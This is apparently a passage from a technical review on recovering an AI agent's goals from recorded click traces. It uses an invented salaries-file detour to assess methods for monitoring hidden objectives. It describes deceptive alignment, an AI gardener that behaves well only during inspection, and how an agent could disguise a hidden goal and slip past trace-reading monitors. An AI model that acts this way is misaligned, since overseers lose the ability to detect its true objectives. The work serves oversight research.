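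These guarantees depend on the error model. If a harness shifted every click 24 pixels down, the agent would open salaries.xlsx on every run, and anyone who modelled its errors as purely random would mistake this for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann point out more generally that repeated mistakes of the same kind bias methods that assume noisy rationality.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid an error model by asking only how bad the behaviour could be. They consider several imperfect demonstrators who share one true reward, and give each a declared limit on how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward $r$ stays in the feasible set if, for every demonstrator $k$,

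$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\varepsilon_k$$

The vector $d_k$ records how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The product $r\cdot d_k$ is the reward the demonstrator earns, the maximum is the most that any behaviour could earn, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the declared limit. To keep the limits comparable, Kim and colleagues scale every reward function so that its values sum to 1.

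Each new demonstrator either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. One of their theorems bounds the remaining error when some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and the demonstrators' declared limits are small. Another requires no near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must differ enough that every badly wrong reward violates at least one limit. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the bound they prove becomes arbitrarily small.

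The result shows that an observer can learn from poor performers without modelling their mistakes in detail. The observer still has to make an assumption, because the limits come from outside the data and must be loose enough to include the true reward. In the invented run, a limit of zero would rule out the plain export, just as Ramírez and Geffner's filter would. A limit that allows the detour into salaries.xlsx keeps the plain export as a possible goal, but it also keeps the hidden goal of viewing the salaries. It keeps the constant reward as well, which Kim and colleagues need further criteria to deal with. Using several agents as the demonstrators would add another problem, because an agent with a hidden objective does not share the others' reward.

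### Changing what the agent faces

Amin and Singh still assume that the agent acts optimally, but they let the observer choose its environments. They first set aside differences between rewards that could never affect behaviour, such as whether the reward is in dollars or cents. The remaining uncertainty comes from watching the agent in too few environments, so the observer can reduce it by testing the agent in more of them.

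In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square labelled x. It may care only about x, or it may also gain a little from a square labelled y on one of those paths. The observer could not learn which from more runs in the same grid. When the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which shows that y matters to it and gives some idea of how much.

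An observer with complete control over the environment can recover the whole reward function by giving the agent a series of choices. The observer first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, discarding half the candidates each time until only the best state is left, and finds the worst in the same way. For each remaining state, the observer then makes the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, and those odds give the state's value. The number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

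Amin and Singh also tested single environments in simulations on a 10 by 10 grid in which the highest reward was 10. Even with the best choice of environment and settings, the largest error on any square was more than 5.

Amin and Singh's method assumes that rewards depend only on the state, which excludes the potentials described earlier. They also acknowledge that nobody can rearrange real software as freely as the method requires, but an experimenter could easily move salaries.xlsx to another folder. An agent that had been misclicking would stop opening the file, while one that wanted to see the salaries might look for it. The experimenter could therefore learn more about event 2 from one run in the new layout than from many repeats in the old one.

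The test could still fail if the agent behaved differently under evaluation. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, illustrates this with two AI gardeners whose owners want a natural garden of native plants. Alpha has come to think that beauty means geometric beds of imported tulips, and explains this openly. Beta understands its owner's taste but prefers a field of grass that is easy to maintain, so it plants native flowers for inspections and removes them afterwards. Young calls Alpha's failure goal drift and Beta's deceptive alignment. Such failures are observationally equivalent when

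$$P(B\mid O=1,\text{drift})\approx P(B\mid O=1,\text{deception})$$

where $B$ is the agent's behaviour and $O=1$ means that it is under observation. Young suggests measuring how much the behaviour depends on observation once the agent's actual goal is held fixed. An observer of traces does not know that goal, so cannot calculate this directly. Young's more practical suggestions include evaluating agents at unpredictable times and preventing them from detecting the evaluation.

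### Beliefs that the data leave open

An agent's next action also depends on what it believes about the world, and an observer who knows the agent's goal may still be unsure of its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that maximises a known utility according to an internal model of causes and effects. The observer has data on the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, and wants to predict what the agent will choose after something in the environment changes.

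Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the original environment. They call the agent weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative is better under every internal model that fits the data. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one decision.

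Their example is an AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. The outcome is 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 otherwise, and it depends on whether the patient's blood pressure is in state 0 or 1 as well as on the treatment. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer sees only the blood pressure, the treatment and the outcome. The table shows what each of two possible internal models predicts. Each pair of numbers gives the outcomes under treatment 0 and treatment 1.

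| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes, both models | Pressure fixed at 1, first model | Pressure fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Under normal conditions the models agree about every patient, and the system should choose treatment 1. Suppose that all the patients then take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The expected utilities of treatments 0 and 1 are now 0.2 and 0.8 in the first model, but 0.8 and 0.4 in the second. A system with the first model would keep using treatment 1, and one with the second would switch to treatment 0. The models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 in the original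 data. More data from the original environment would not resolve this, because these patients would still never appear with a blood pressure of 1.

Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when the change consists of fixing a variable $Z$ at a value $z$. If the outcome $Y$ is 0 or 1 and the agent receives no other information about the case, the observer can rule out $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

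$$P_d(Y=1,Z=z)>P_{d^*}(Y=1,Z=z)+1-P_{d^*}(Z=z)$$

$P_d$ is a probability in the original environment when the agent chooses $d$. The left side is the worst $d$ could do after the change, if every case not previously seen at $Z=z$ turned out badly. The right side is the best $d^*$ could do, if all those cases turned out well. The full theorem uses the same kind of comparison when the agent also has information about the individual case.

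In the medical example, 40% of patients have a blood pressure of 1. After the change, treatment 1 could score anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, and treatment 0 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, only the results for the other 10% would be unknown. A treatment that had succeeded with 80% of all patients would then beat one that had succeeded with 10%, because the second could reach at most 20%.

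The same problem can arise on a desktop. An agent may have worked with files that were read-only or writable depending on who owned them, and an administrator may then make every file read-only. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possible models. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, no past behaviour lets the observer rule out any decision the agent might then make.

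Their theorem is about beliefs and behaviour in new settings. It does not show whether an observer can recover the goal, because the utility is already in the data. They also consider an agent that has learned to pursue a proxy for the recorded utility. If the observer assumes nothing about how the proxy relates to that utility, the data put no limit on the agent's preferences in the new setting. If the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the recorded utility is 1, the data still give some information about those preferences, though less than they would without the proxy. A log of clicks usually contains no measure of utility, so a reader has to guess both the agent's goal and its beliefs, and an error in one guess can hide an error in the other.

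### How long two goals can look alike

Even goals that an observer can eventually tell apart may produce the same actions for much of a run. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure this with worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of opening steps that optimal plans for different goals can share. It depends on the environment and the possible goals, so a designer can calculate it before any agent acts.

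With the invented step counts from the previous section, exporting the March budget as a PDF from the desktop takes at least five steps: open the Finance folder, open budget.xlsx, select March, click the export button and press Enter. Printing it on paper takes seven steps, either through the workbook's print menu or by exporting the PDF and printing it from the viewer that opens. The worst-case distinctiveness is five, because an agent that wants a paper copy can complete all five export steps before the observer sees any difference.

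*Goal recognition design* also proposes removing actions so that agents reveal their goals sooner. If an administrator removed the print command from the PDF viewer, printing would still take seven steps, all of them through the workbook. The two goals would then share only their first three steps, and neither would take longer than before.

This change would not help with an agent that intended to export the budget and then look at the salaries. The agent would still complete all five export steps first, so a recording that stopped when the PDF appeared would not reveal the second part of the goal. Wasted steps can also prolong the ambiguity. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extends the measure to agents that depart from optimal plans, intentionally or naively.

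### Whether a goal is a fact about the agent

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has a true goal, which the observer might fail to find. Some philosophers and computer scientists think of goals differently. Bellot and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats talk of goals and beliefs as a way to explain and predict a system without knowing its inner workings. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Whether or not the bear has this belief, the description is useful because it helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

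MacDermott and colleagues turned a similar idea into a numerical measure. According to Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the measure treats a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the decision can be predicted well by assuming it optimises that function. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze gets the lowest score for seeking cheese, and one that always takes the single best turn gets the highest. For a computer-use agent, the measure would compare how well different goals predicted its clicks.

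Rajcic and Søgaard object that the result depends on how the observer sets up the problem. If the maze has no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any other mouse. MacDermott and colleagues rule this case out by proving that a system cannot be goal-directed towards a utility it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply with a maze that has a black hole instead of cheese. The mouse ends up there whichever way it turns, and whether its choices "affect" the outcome depends on how the modeller describes them. They also imagine two mice that respond to each other's moves. Each mouse's best choice then depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

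Their objection about detail matters most for action traces. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Likewise, an agent may want to export the March budget, or to export it after looking at the March salaries. The more detailed goal fits the invented run better because it explains events 2 to 4. But an observer can always add a detail to explain another odd click, and one who kept doing so would end up with Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever the agent did.

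Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. Some attributions are still better than others. Once observers agree on the candidate goals, the model of the environment and the scoring rule, they can check which goal better predicts the clicks and test it again in a new layout. The choice of candidates is harder to defend, because they do not come from the trace.

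Other researchers treat goals as internal states that cause behaviour and look for them in a model's activations. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this avoids the difficulty, because researchers still have to decide which internal patterns count as a goal and how finely to distinguish goals. Activations do provide evidence that an action trace lacks, which could matter when two goals predict the same clicks.

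On both views, it would make sense to investigate event 2 by moving salaries.xlsx and watching what the agent does next. The views would differ only if, after every such test, the misclick explanation and the deliberate-look explanation predicted the agent's behaviour equally well. Someone who regards goals as internal states would say that one explanation was still true and the other false. On Rajcic and Søgaard's view, there might be nothing further to find out.

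## Tests on recorded sessions whose task is known

Researchers can work out from theory which goals an observer could never tell apart, but to measure how often a reader of ordinary recordings gets the goal right, they need sessions whose goal is already known. Datasets made for training agents contain thousands of these. In each session, a person carries out a written task while software records the screens and actions.

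Agents learn in training to produce actions from a task. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) reversed this. They showed a reader the screenshots and actions, but not the task, and asked for the task in a sentence. To their knowledge, nobody had previously asked for a free-form description of a user's goal from interface activity. Most earlier systems worked from text, such as search queries, and chose a category from a fixed list.

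People produced all the sessions in the researchers' test. For Mind2Web, annotators proposed tasks on popular websites and recorded themselves doing them, one website per task. For Android in the Zoo, a filtered part of a larger collection, people performed tasks on emulated phones. The web recordings include the name of the element each action hit, but the names can be ambiguous. A shopping page may have an "Add to Cart" button beside every item, so the researchers drew a red box around the one the person clicked. The phone recordings give only the coordinates of each tap, so the researchers drew the taps on the screenshots.

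A single session can fit several tasks. Someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may have wanted that restaurant, any sushi, or any restaurant nearby. Berkovitch and colleagues expect the reader to give the most likely task, given the kinds of tasks in the dataset, so part of the score depends on having a good prior.

### When two descriptions name the same goal

Two people rarely describe a task in the same words, so the researchers needed a test of whether two descriptions mean the same thing. They begin with fulfilment. A session fulfils a task if it completes what the task requires or, when the task is a question, shows the information it asks for. Task $A$ then satisfies task $B$ if every reasonable session that fulfils $A$ would also fulfil $B$ in the same interface. If $F(A)$ is the set of reasonable sessions that fulfil $A$, the condition is

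$$F(A)\subseteq F(B)$$

Two task descriptions match if completing either task also completes the other, and match partially if this holds in only one direction. For example, "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" partially matches "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", because buying a ticket for a later train would complete only the second task. Whether descriptions match can also depend on the interface. "Find a large dining table" matches "find a dining table for 10 to 12 people" if the website classifies tables of that size as large.

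In the invented run, "look at the March salaries, then export the March budget" satisfies "export the March budget", but not the other way round. The eight events fulfil both goals. If the agent did have the hidden goal, a reader who mentioned only the export would score a partial match, as would a reader who forgot that the train ticket had to be the earliest. Both get the same score because the relation doesn't measure how much the missing part matters.

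Judging satisfaction takes some discretion because the judge must decide what a user could have known in advance. Three of the researchers judged the same sessions and agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for satisfaction on the web and 0.86 on Android. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o's kappa against the human judgements was only 0.48. The results below come from human judges.

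### Goals that leave no trace

Two language-processing practitioners who had not seen the datasets each described 50 sessions from Mind2Web and 50 from Android in the Zoo. For each dataset, the researchers also scored 100 descriptions from GPT-4 Turbo and 100 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives percentages of sessions.

| Descriptions compared | Mind2Web: match | Partial | None | Android: match | Partial | None |
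|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and the hidden task | 80 | 13 | 7 | 76 | 22 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and the hidden task | 58 | 22 | 20 | 57 | 26 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and the hidden task | 44 | 42 | 14 | 59 | 19 | 22 |
| One person and the other | 81 | 10 | 9 | 94 | 4 | 2 |

On Android, the two people agreed with each other in 94% of sessions, but their descriptions matched the hidden task in only 76%, so they were often wrong in the same way. In most of the mismatches Berkovitch and colleagues examined, the phone was already in the state the task required. For example, one task was to turn on WiFi, which was already on. The recording contained no action that indicated the goal, so the readers wrote something more general, such as "Show WiFi settings".

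That was a reasonable description of what the person did. A reader could have done better only by guessing that people who open WiFi settings usually want to turn WiFi on. An experimenter could distinguish the two goals by repeating the session with WiFi initially off.

Both readers also got a second case wrong, even though the person made a clear choice. The task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels on a rental site. Only one truck had them, and it was also the cheapest. Nothing the person did earlier suggested that the wheels mattered, so both readers assumed the most common reason for choosing that truck, its price, and wrote that the goal was to book the cheapest one.

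Most web sessions were clearer than this. In 72% of the Mind2Web sessions, the hidden task and both readers' descriptions all matched. People did much better than the models on these sessions, and some of the models' mistakes came from failing to read the screen correctly. The models missed some details and invented others. On Android, they often got wrong whether a setting had ended up on or off, a mistake people never made when the task was specific.

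Some of the models' descriptions included things the user could not have known at the start. For example, when a person looking for recent news about Apple stock clicks on an article, the model's description gives reading that article as the goal. This error would be a serious fault in a monitor. If the agent in the invented run opened salaries.xlsx while searching for the right March sheet, a monitor with this fault would identify the salaries as the agent's original goal.

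Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably misread fewer screens. Better screen reading would not help with the WiFi session, because its screens do not contain the answer.

### Describing each step before inferring the goal

In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) wanted a model small enough to run on the user's device, so that screenshots could stay there. Small models did poorly when given a whole session at once, so the researchers split the work into two stages.

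In the first stage, a model summarises one step at a time. Its input includes the steps before and after, and it lists the relevant details on the screen and what the user did. It puts any guesses about the user's intent in a separate field, which the software deletes. The researchers added this field because the model tended to speculate, and its guesses could mislead the second stage.

A second model then generates the goal from the summaries, without the screenshots. Cohen and colleagues trained it on sessions with known tasks, and at first it invented details. The written tasks included some details that were missing from the summaries, so the model learned to add facts that were not in its input. To prevent this, they had a larger model delete from each training task anything that the summaries did not mention.

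The method was tested on sessions recorded by people, from Mind2Web and from AndroidControl, which has 15,283 phone sessions. The measure splits each task description into facts, such as "book a flight" and "the flight is on Friday". Precision is the share of predicted facts that are in the true task, and recall is the share of true facts that are in the prediction. F1 combines the two.

| Method | Mind2Web, F1 | AndroidControl, F1 |
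|---|---|---|
| Small model, whole session, prompted to reason step by step | 0.659 | 0.594 |
| Small model, trained on whole sessions | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Small model, two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Large model (Gemini 1.5 Pro), whole session, prompted to reason step by step | 0.730 | 0.634 |

The two stages considerably improved the results of the small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, on Mind2Web. Its lead over the large model is less certain, because the scores come from a language model and had a standard deviation of 0.016 when the scoring was repeated.

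AndroidControl also has sessions like the WiFi one. In one of them, the task was to delete all emails from a particular sender who had sent none. Cohen and colleagues had experts watch 100 AndroidControl sessions and write down the goal they saw in each. The two-stage method's F1 rose from 0.596 when scored against the original tasks to 0.701 when scored against the experts' descriptions, and the large model's rose from 0.635 to 0.724.

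The experts' descriptions are a fairer test of whether a model can interpret a recording, but they leave out any goal that the recording does not reveal. Leaving out these goals is sensible when the model is meant to be a helpful assistant. But people who use a model to monitor for hidden objectives need to know how often such goals occur, and a test with the corrected labels can't measure that.

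Cohen and colleagues also found that, on Mind2Web, the summaries lost 16% of the facts in the true tasks, and the second stage lost 18% of those that remained. Without the neighbouring steps as context, F1 fell from 0.752 to 0.711, the largest drop from removing any one part of the method.

Training the second stage raised its precision from 0.719 to 0.814 but lowered its recall from 0.802 to 0.746. The untrained version might be better for monitoring. The trained model learns which details belong in a task description, and written tasks don't mention opening the wrong file for a few seconds, so it might well leave out the visit to salaries.xlsx. The step summaries would be worth keeping for the same reason, since a reviewer could check "opened salaries.xlsx" against the screenshot before deciding what it meant.

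### Splitting a continuous stream

Each of these sessions contains only one task, but a monitor that watches a phone or desktop all day first has to find where one task ends and the next begins. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for this problem, built from real and generated phone use.

A smartphone manufacturer collected the real part, which contains 13,149 intentions from 90 people, in March and April 2024. Whenever a person switched apps, the recorder prompted them to describe briefly what they were using the current app for. These descriptions are the labels, and they may be closer to people's actual goals than a task set by a researcher would be. The participants knew that the study was about inferring intentions, and they could have withheld some of their own.

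The generated part is much larger, with 59,362 intentions. A language model generated them to fit profiles of real or imaginary users, and an agent called UI-TARS carried them out on emulated phones. Another model then judged whether each run had reached its goal, and the researchers discarded the 13% it rejected. They used the generated data only for training and took every test session from the real part.

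A model receives a written description of each action in a stream that covers five intentions. It has to divide the stream by intention and describe the intention behind each part. Before training, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, placed the boundaries correctly for 12% of intentions. After training, it placed all of them correctly, but its descriptions were much less accurate, with an average similarity to the true intentions of 0.49, where 1 means the same meaning. On data from ten people who were not in the training set, it placed the boundaries correctly for 92.5% of intentions, and its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.45.

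The perfect score is weak evidence that the model inferred people's goals. The recorder had set the true boundaries where people switched apps, and the action descriptions are meant to begin with the app's name, so a model could score highly just by making a cut whenever the name changed.

That rule would be little use on a desktop. The agent in the invented run goes from the file list to the spreadsheet program, back to the file list, and into the spreadsheet program again, so the rule would divide one export into four intentions. If both workbooks had been open in the same program and the agent had moved between them, the rule would not have divided the run.

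The descriptions are the better test of goal inference. Yan and colleagues found that, in 100 sessions the model had divided correctly, its low-scoring descriptions were mostly too general or lacked details. Training only on runs with imaginary users gave good boundaries, at 95.7%, but the lowest similarity of any training set, at 0.35. A language model had invented the goals in those runs, which may explain the low similarity, so the comparison does not show whether the agent's way of clicking makes its runs a poor guide to people's goals.

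### From raw events to a tree of goals

*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* addresses a harder version of the problem, in which tasks may interrupt one another and the number of tasks is not given. Its method, Task Model Induction, uses a language model at every stage.

The model first compares the screenshots from before and after each event, and reports the action, the application and the item affected. For event 2 of the invented run, it might write "opened salaries.xlsx in the spreadsheet program". Its instructions allow it to use the later screenshot to see what changed, but not to infer the intention behind the event. It would therefore write the same sentence whether the file was opened by a misclick or deliberately.

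The method then groups events at two levels. A semantic action is a run of events that make one meaningful change, such as editing a paragraph. The model finds these by working backwards, because only later events confirm that a change was finished. An activity is a group of semantic actions with one local objective. The model finds activities by working forwards, because the earlier context shows when the person took up the objective. An activity ends when the person achieves the objective, abandons it or replaces it with another.

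Next, the method takes the activities in order and assigns each one to a task, starting a new task if none fits. For every task it keeps a short summary and a list of identifiers, such as file names and web addresses. In one recorded session, a website appears first as a code folder called study-frontend and later as the address review-trial.web.app. The identifiers let the method link both to the same project. After the last activity, it merges tasks that have the same objective.

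The visit to salaries.xlsx would be hard to classify because it shares a folder, a program and the month of March with the budget export but has a different file name. The method could treat it as part of the export or as a separate task, and whether a reviewer noticed the visit would largely depend on that choice.

Finally, the method builds two descriptions of each task and combines them. One is a tree of goals, with the overall objective at the top, sub-goals below it and the observed activities at the bottom. The other describes the procedure using three structures: steps in sequence, a loop over a set of items, and a loop that continues until some condition holds. The two descriptions can differ. For example, if a person sets up accounts for several reviewers, the goal tree may contain a separate sub-goal for each reviewer, while the procedure contains one loop. The combined version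 keeps the loop and restores steps missing from either description.

A program checks that every activity has a place in the goal tree. This stops the method from omitting detours, but it also forces the model to give each one a purpose. An accidental visit to salaries.xlsx might appear as "identify the correct workbook". The researchers found a related problem in their own results. Long stretches of repair and checking became sub-goals that described what the person did rather than a clear outcome.

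The procedure cannot represent a choice between alternatives. Recordings show the option a person took, but seldom show that they were making a decision or what they would have done otherwise. One explanation of event 2 is that the agent planned to look in salaries.xlsx and try budget.xlsx if that was the wrong workbook. The procedure could only represent this plan as a fixed sequence of opening one file, closing it and opening the other. The screenshot shows that budget.xlsx was available, but not whether the agent considered it.

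### How well the method recovers tasks

The main tests use 38 recordings of people at work, which Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues collected to compare human and agent workflows. The recordings cover 15 tasks, such as data analysis and design, and last about 43 hours in total. Each recording has only one assigned task, so the researchers had to create the interruptions. For each of 126 mixtures, they took 2 to 15 recordings, cut each one into two, three or four pieces at random points, and shuffled the pieces together.

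They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index. It considers every pair of activities and checks whether the method and the true labels agree about putting the two in the same task. It then corrects for chance:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{M-E}$$

$S$ is the observed agreement, $E$ is the agreement expected from random grouping, and $M$ is the maximum possible agreement. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. On average, Task Model Induction scored 0.974 and its count of the tasks was off by 0.48. It could not have done this from the open program alone, because 97% of the task pairs in the mixtures shared a program.

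The mixtures were still easier to separate than real interruptions in some ways. Every piece contained at least ten activities, while the visit to salaries.xlsx would be one activity at most. The pieces also came from separate recordings, so differences between the desktops may have helped the method separate them. An agent with a hidden objective would pursue it on the same desktop as its assigned task, and probably among the same files.

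The researchers examined a sample of the method's decisions and found 68 labels in which it had treated part of a task as a separate task. In about a third of these, the person had in fact switched to something personal. The scoring counted the split as an error because each recording had only one label, but a monitor would want personal activity separated from the assigned work.

In another test, the researchers left the recordings whole and had two models judge whether the method had identified the assigned task. GPT-5.5 accepted the result for 36 of the 38 recordings, and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 34. For runs by coding agents, the two judges accepted 69 and 73 of 74, but these agents worked through commands and other tool calls, which are much easier to interpret than clicks. The test also included only successful runs. The judges checked whether the assigned task was among those the method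 found, so the results show little about how well the method would find an additional one.

The researchers also had language models judge whether each step in the reconstructed procedures accurately described what had happened. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the method scored 74.9%, compared with 30.3% for an existing tool that summarises a session phase by phase. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 87.8% and 68.6%. Both judges preferred the new method, but its lead was 44.6 points with GPT-5.5 and only 19.2 with Claude Sonnet 5. These scores do not measure how many steps were missing, although the abstract describes the 74.9% as the share of steps that the method reconstructs.

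Accuracy was lower where people made mistakes or searched for something. Under GPT-5.5, 66.7% of the descriptions were accurate in those stretches, compared with 79.9% in straightforward ones. The judge accepted about 60% of the boundaries between sub-goals there, compared with 79% in straightforward stretches. Nearly every recording contained a stretch with mistakes or searching. Event 2 may well belong to one, and if so, a reviewer would be relying on the method where it is less accurate.

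### From people with one task to agents with a hidden one

The recordings differ in who acted and in how the researchers treated failure, and both affect how far the results apply to monitoring.

| Recordings | Who acted | Where the hidden goal came from | Treatment of failed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | People | Written task | Rejected in the hand-scored test |
| Android in the Zoo | People | Written task | Rejected in the hand-scored test |
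| AndroidControl | People | Written task | No check during collection |
| Yan and colleagues, real part | People | The person's own statement | No check described |
| Yan and colleagues, generated part | Agent on emulated phones | Language model | Discarded; training only |
| Work recordings | People | Assigned task | All 38 kept |
| Coding-agent runs | Agents using tool calls | Assigned task | Excluded |

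None of these tests measured how well a reader can recover an agent's goal from the agent's own clicks. The only agent runs are in the generated data, which was used for training. The 80% and 58% on Mind2Web therefore measure how well goals can be recovered from people's sessions, and an agent's habits could make its goals easier or harder to recognise.

Leaving out failures also changes the problem, because a monitor has to allow for the possibility that an agent tried to do one thing and did another. Berkovitch and colleagues assume that the session fulfils the person's goal, and they count a description of the goal as wrong if the session does not fulfil it. Suppose the agent in the invented run had stayed in salaries.xlsx by mistake and exported its March sheet. The true goal would still be to export the budget, but under this rule that answer would be marked wrong, and "export the March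 salaries" could be marked right.

The satisfaction relation is still useful when the monitor knows the assigned task. A reader who does not know the task could describe the goal from the trace, and the monitor could compare that description with the assigned task. If the inferred goal satisfies the assigned task but the assigned task does not satisfy the inferred goal, the reader has found something extra, which may be a hidden objective. If only the assigned task satisfies the inferred goal, the reader's description may just be vague.

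Such a check would produce many false alarms. On Mind2Web, where the people had no known hidden objectives, 42% of Gemini's descriptions and 20% of the human readers' did not fully match the task. Looking only for extra goals would reduce these numbers, but Berkovitch and colleagues do not report how many partial matches added to the task and how many left part of it out. They do say that Gemini tended to add too much detail, which would look like an extra goal.

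The people in these recordings also had no apparent reason to disguise what they were doing. An agent that wanted to conceal a goal could choose actions that also served its assigned task. The truck session suggests this might work, since a coincidence of price and wheel size misled both readers.

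## Comparing event logs by pattern, effort and timing

In the tests on recorded sessions, a reader saw one session and had to say what the person wanted. Researchers who study logs of computer use more often compare sessions with one another, or with a model of how the task should go. These comparisons can reveal an unusual sequence of actions or a slow step, but they help an observer learn about the agent's goal only if the observer knows what is normal for that agent.

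### Task models, recurring patterns and processes

The oldest of these methods start from the task. GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules) breaks a goal down into the methods that achieve it and the elementary operators in each method. The selection rules predict which method a person will choose. The keystroke-level model keeps only the operators, such as pressing a key or pointing with the mouse, and predicts how long a practised user will take by adding up a standard time for each. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues note that researchers typically build these models from the top down for a task they already know.

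For the budget.xlsx trace, a GOMS analyst would write down the goal of exporting the March sheet, with methods for opening a workbook, selecting a sheet and exporting it. Events 1 and 5 to 8 fit this model, so events 2 to 4 stand out as a detour, which the model doesn't explain. The keystroke-level model is less useful here because its times are for people. It allows about a second for pointing at a target, while the agent's events come 5.4 seconds apart on average, probably because the language model needs most of that time to read the screenshot and choose an action. The March salaries were on screen for 5.2 seconds, slightly less than that average, so the timing gives no sign that the agent lingered over them.

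Sequential pattern mining searches many traces for ordered series of actions that recur, and it needs no task model. In the raw events of the invented run, it would find little besides the repeated click at (388, 742). If someone first translated the clicks into "open a workbook" and "select March", the pair would appear twice, and a reader might conclude that the agent was working through the folder file by file. Mining algorithms also usually discard patterns below some minimum frequency, so they would drop a visit to the payroll that happened in one run out of a thousand.

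Process mining reconstructs the flow of a procedure from a log, for instance as a map of which activity follows which, or checks the log against a prescribed flow. Each event needs a time, a typed activity such as "open workbook", and a case identifier, such as an invoice number, that marks which events belong together. A raw action trace has the times but no typed activities, and the analyst has to decide what counts as a case. If the whole run is one case, the log shows an export with a detour. If each workbook is a case, the log shows two short histories: the agent opened the salaries, selected March and closed the file, and it opened the budget, selected March and exported it. The second choice makes the visit to the salaries file look like a completed task. Over many runs, process mining could count how often agents open salaries.xlsx on the way to budget.xlsx, but a high count could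 result from either a preference or a constant error in the click coordinates.

### Four levels of labels

Pattern mining and process mining depend on labels that mean the same thing in every trace. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues built MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing) to produce such labels. The table shows its four levels, with the labels it might give to event 2.

| Level | What it describes | Possible label for event 2 | How MAP sets the label |
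|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operation | The physical input | double primary click | By rule |
| 2. Function and consequence | What the input did, to which element, and what changed | select (list item) → open (file) | "Select" by rule; the rest by a language model, from fixed lists |
| 3. Method | The immediate procedure, the item and the kind of workspace | open (salaries.xlsx) in (spreadsheet) | By a language model; only the item is free text |
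| 4. Goal | The outcome that several methods serve | export the March budget as a PDF | By a language model, in free text |

There are only eight operations, and a dictionary of about 400 keyboard shortcuts separates commands from ordinary typing. MAP merges consecutive pointer movements and consecutive scrolls because recorders log them at different rates. The language model, Claude Sonnet 5, chooses from fixed lists of 28 consequences and 13 methods, including open, edit, search, verify and dismiss, and can also answer "unknown". It receives the recorded actions and their interface context, such as the window title and the element in focus. It does not receive the task description or any screenshots, so it could name salaries.xlsx only if the recorder had captured the file name as text.

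The level 3 instructions make a hidden objective harder to find, because the model must keep corrections, retries and recovery inside the procedure they support. If the model treated event 2 as a slip, it should label events 2 to 4 as part of opening budget.xlsx, and the payroll visit would not appear at level 3. "Open salaries.xlsx" would remain only if the model treated the event as deliberate. The label therefore depends on whether the model thinks the visit was deliberate, which is what a monitor would want the label to help determine. Level 4 could hide the visit in the same way as Task Model Induction's goal tree, since every method must belong to exactly one goal and a goal should normally contain several methods.

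Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared MAP's output with manual labels for 2,342 actions in 30 traces from people and agents. Agreement ranged from 77.3% for the element that changed to 87.3% for the consequence, and was 79.5% for the method. Most method errors were about where a procedure began or ended. Of the 136 method errors the researchers inspected, 6.6% had the right boundaries but the wrong method.

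Those figures do not cover the goals at level 4 or the name of the item at level 3. That name is the only part of the first three levels that distinguishes opening the payroll from opening the budget. Agreement on methods averaged 93% for five agent traces from the dataset the researchers had used to develop the method list, but 63% for five agent traces from another dataset.

### Three measures of similarity

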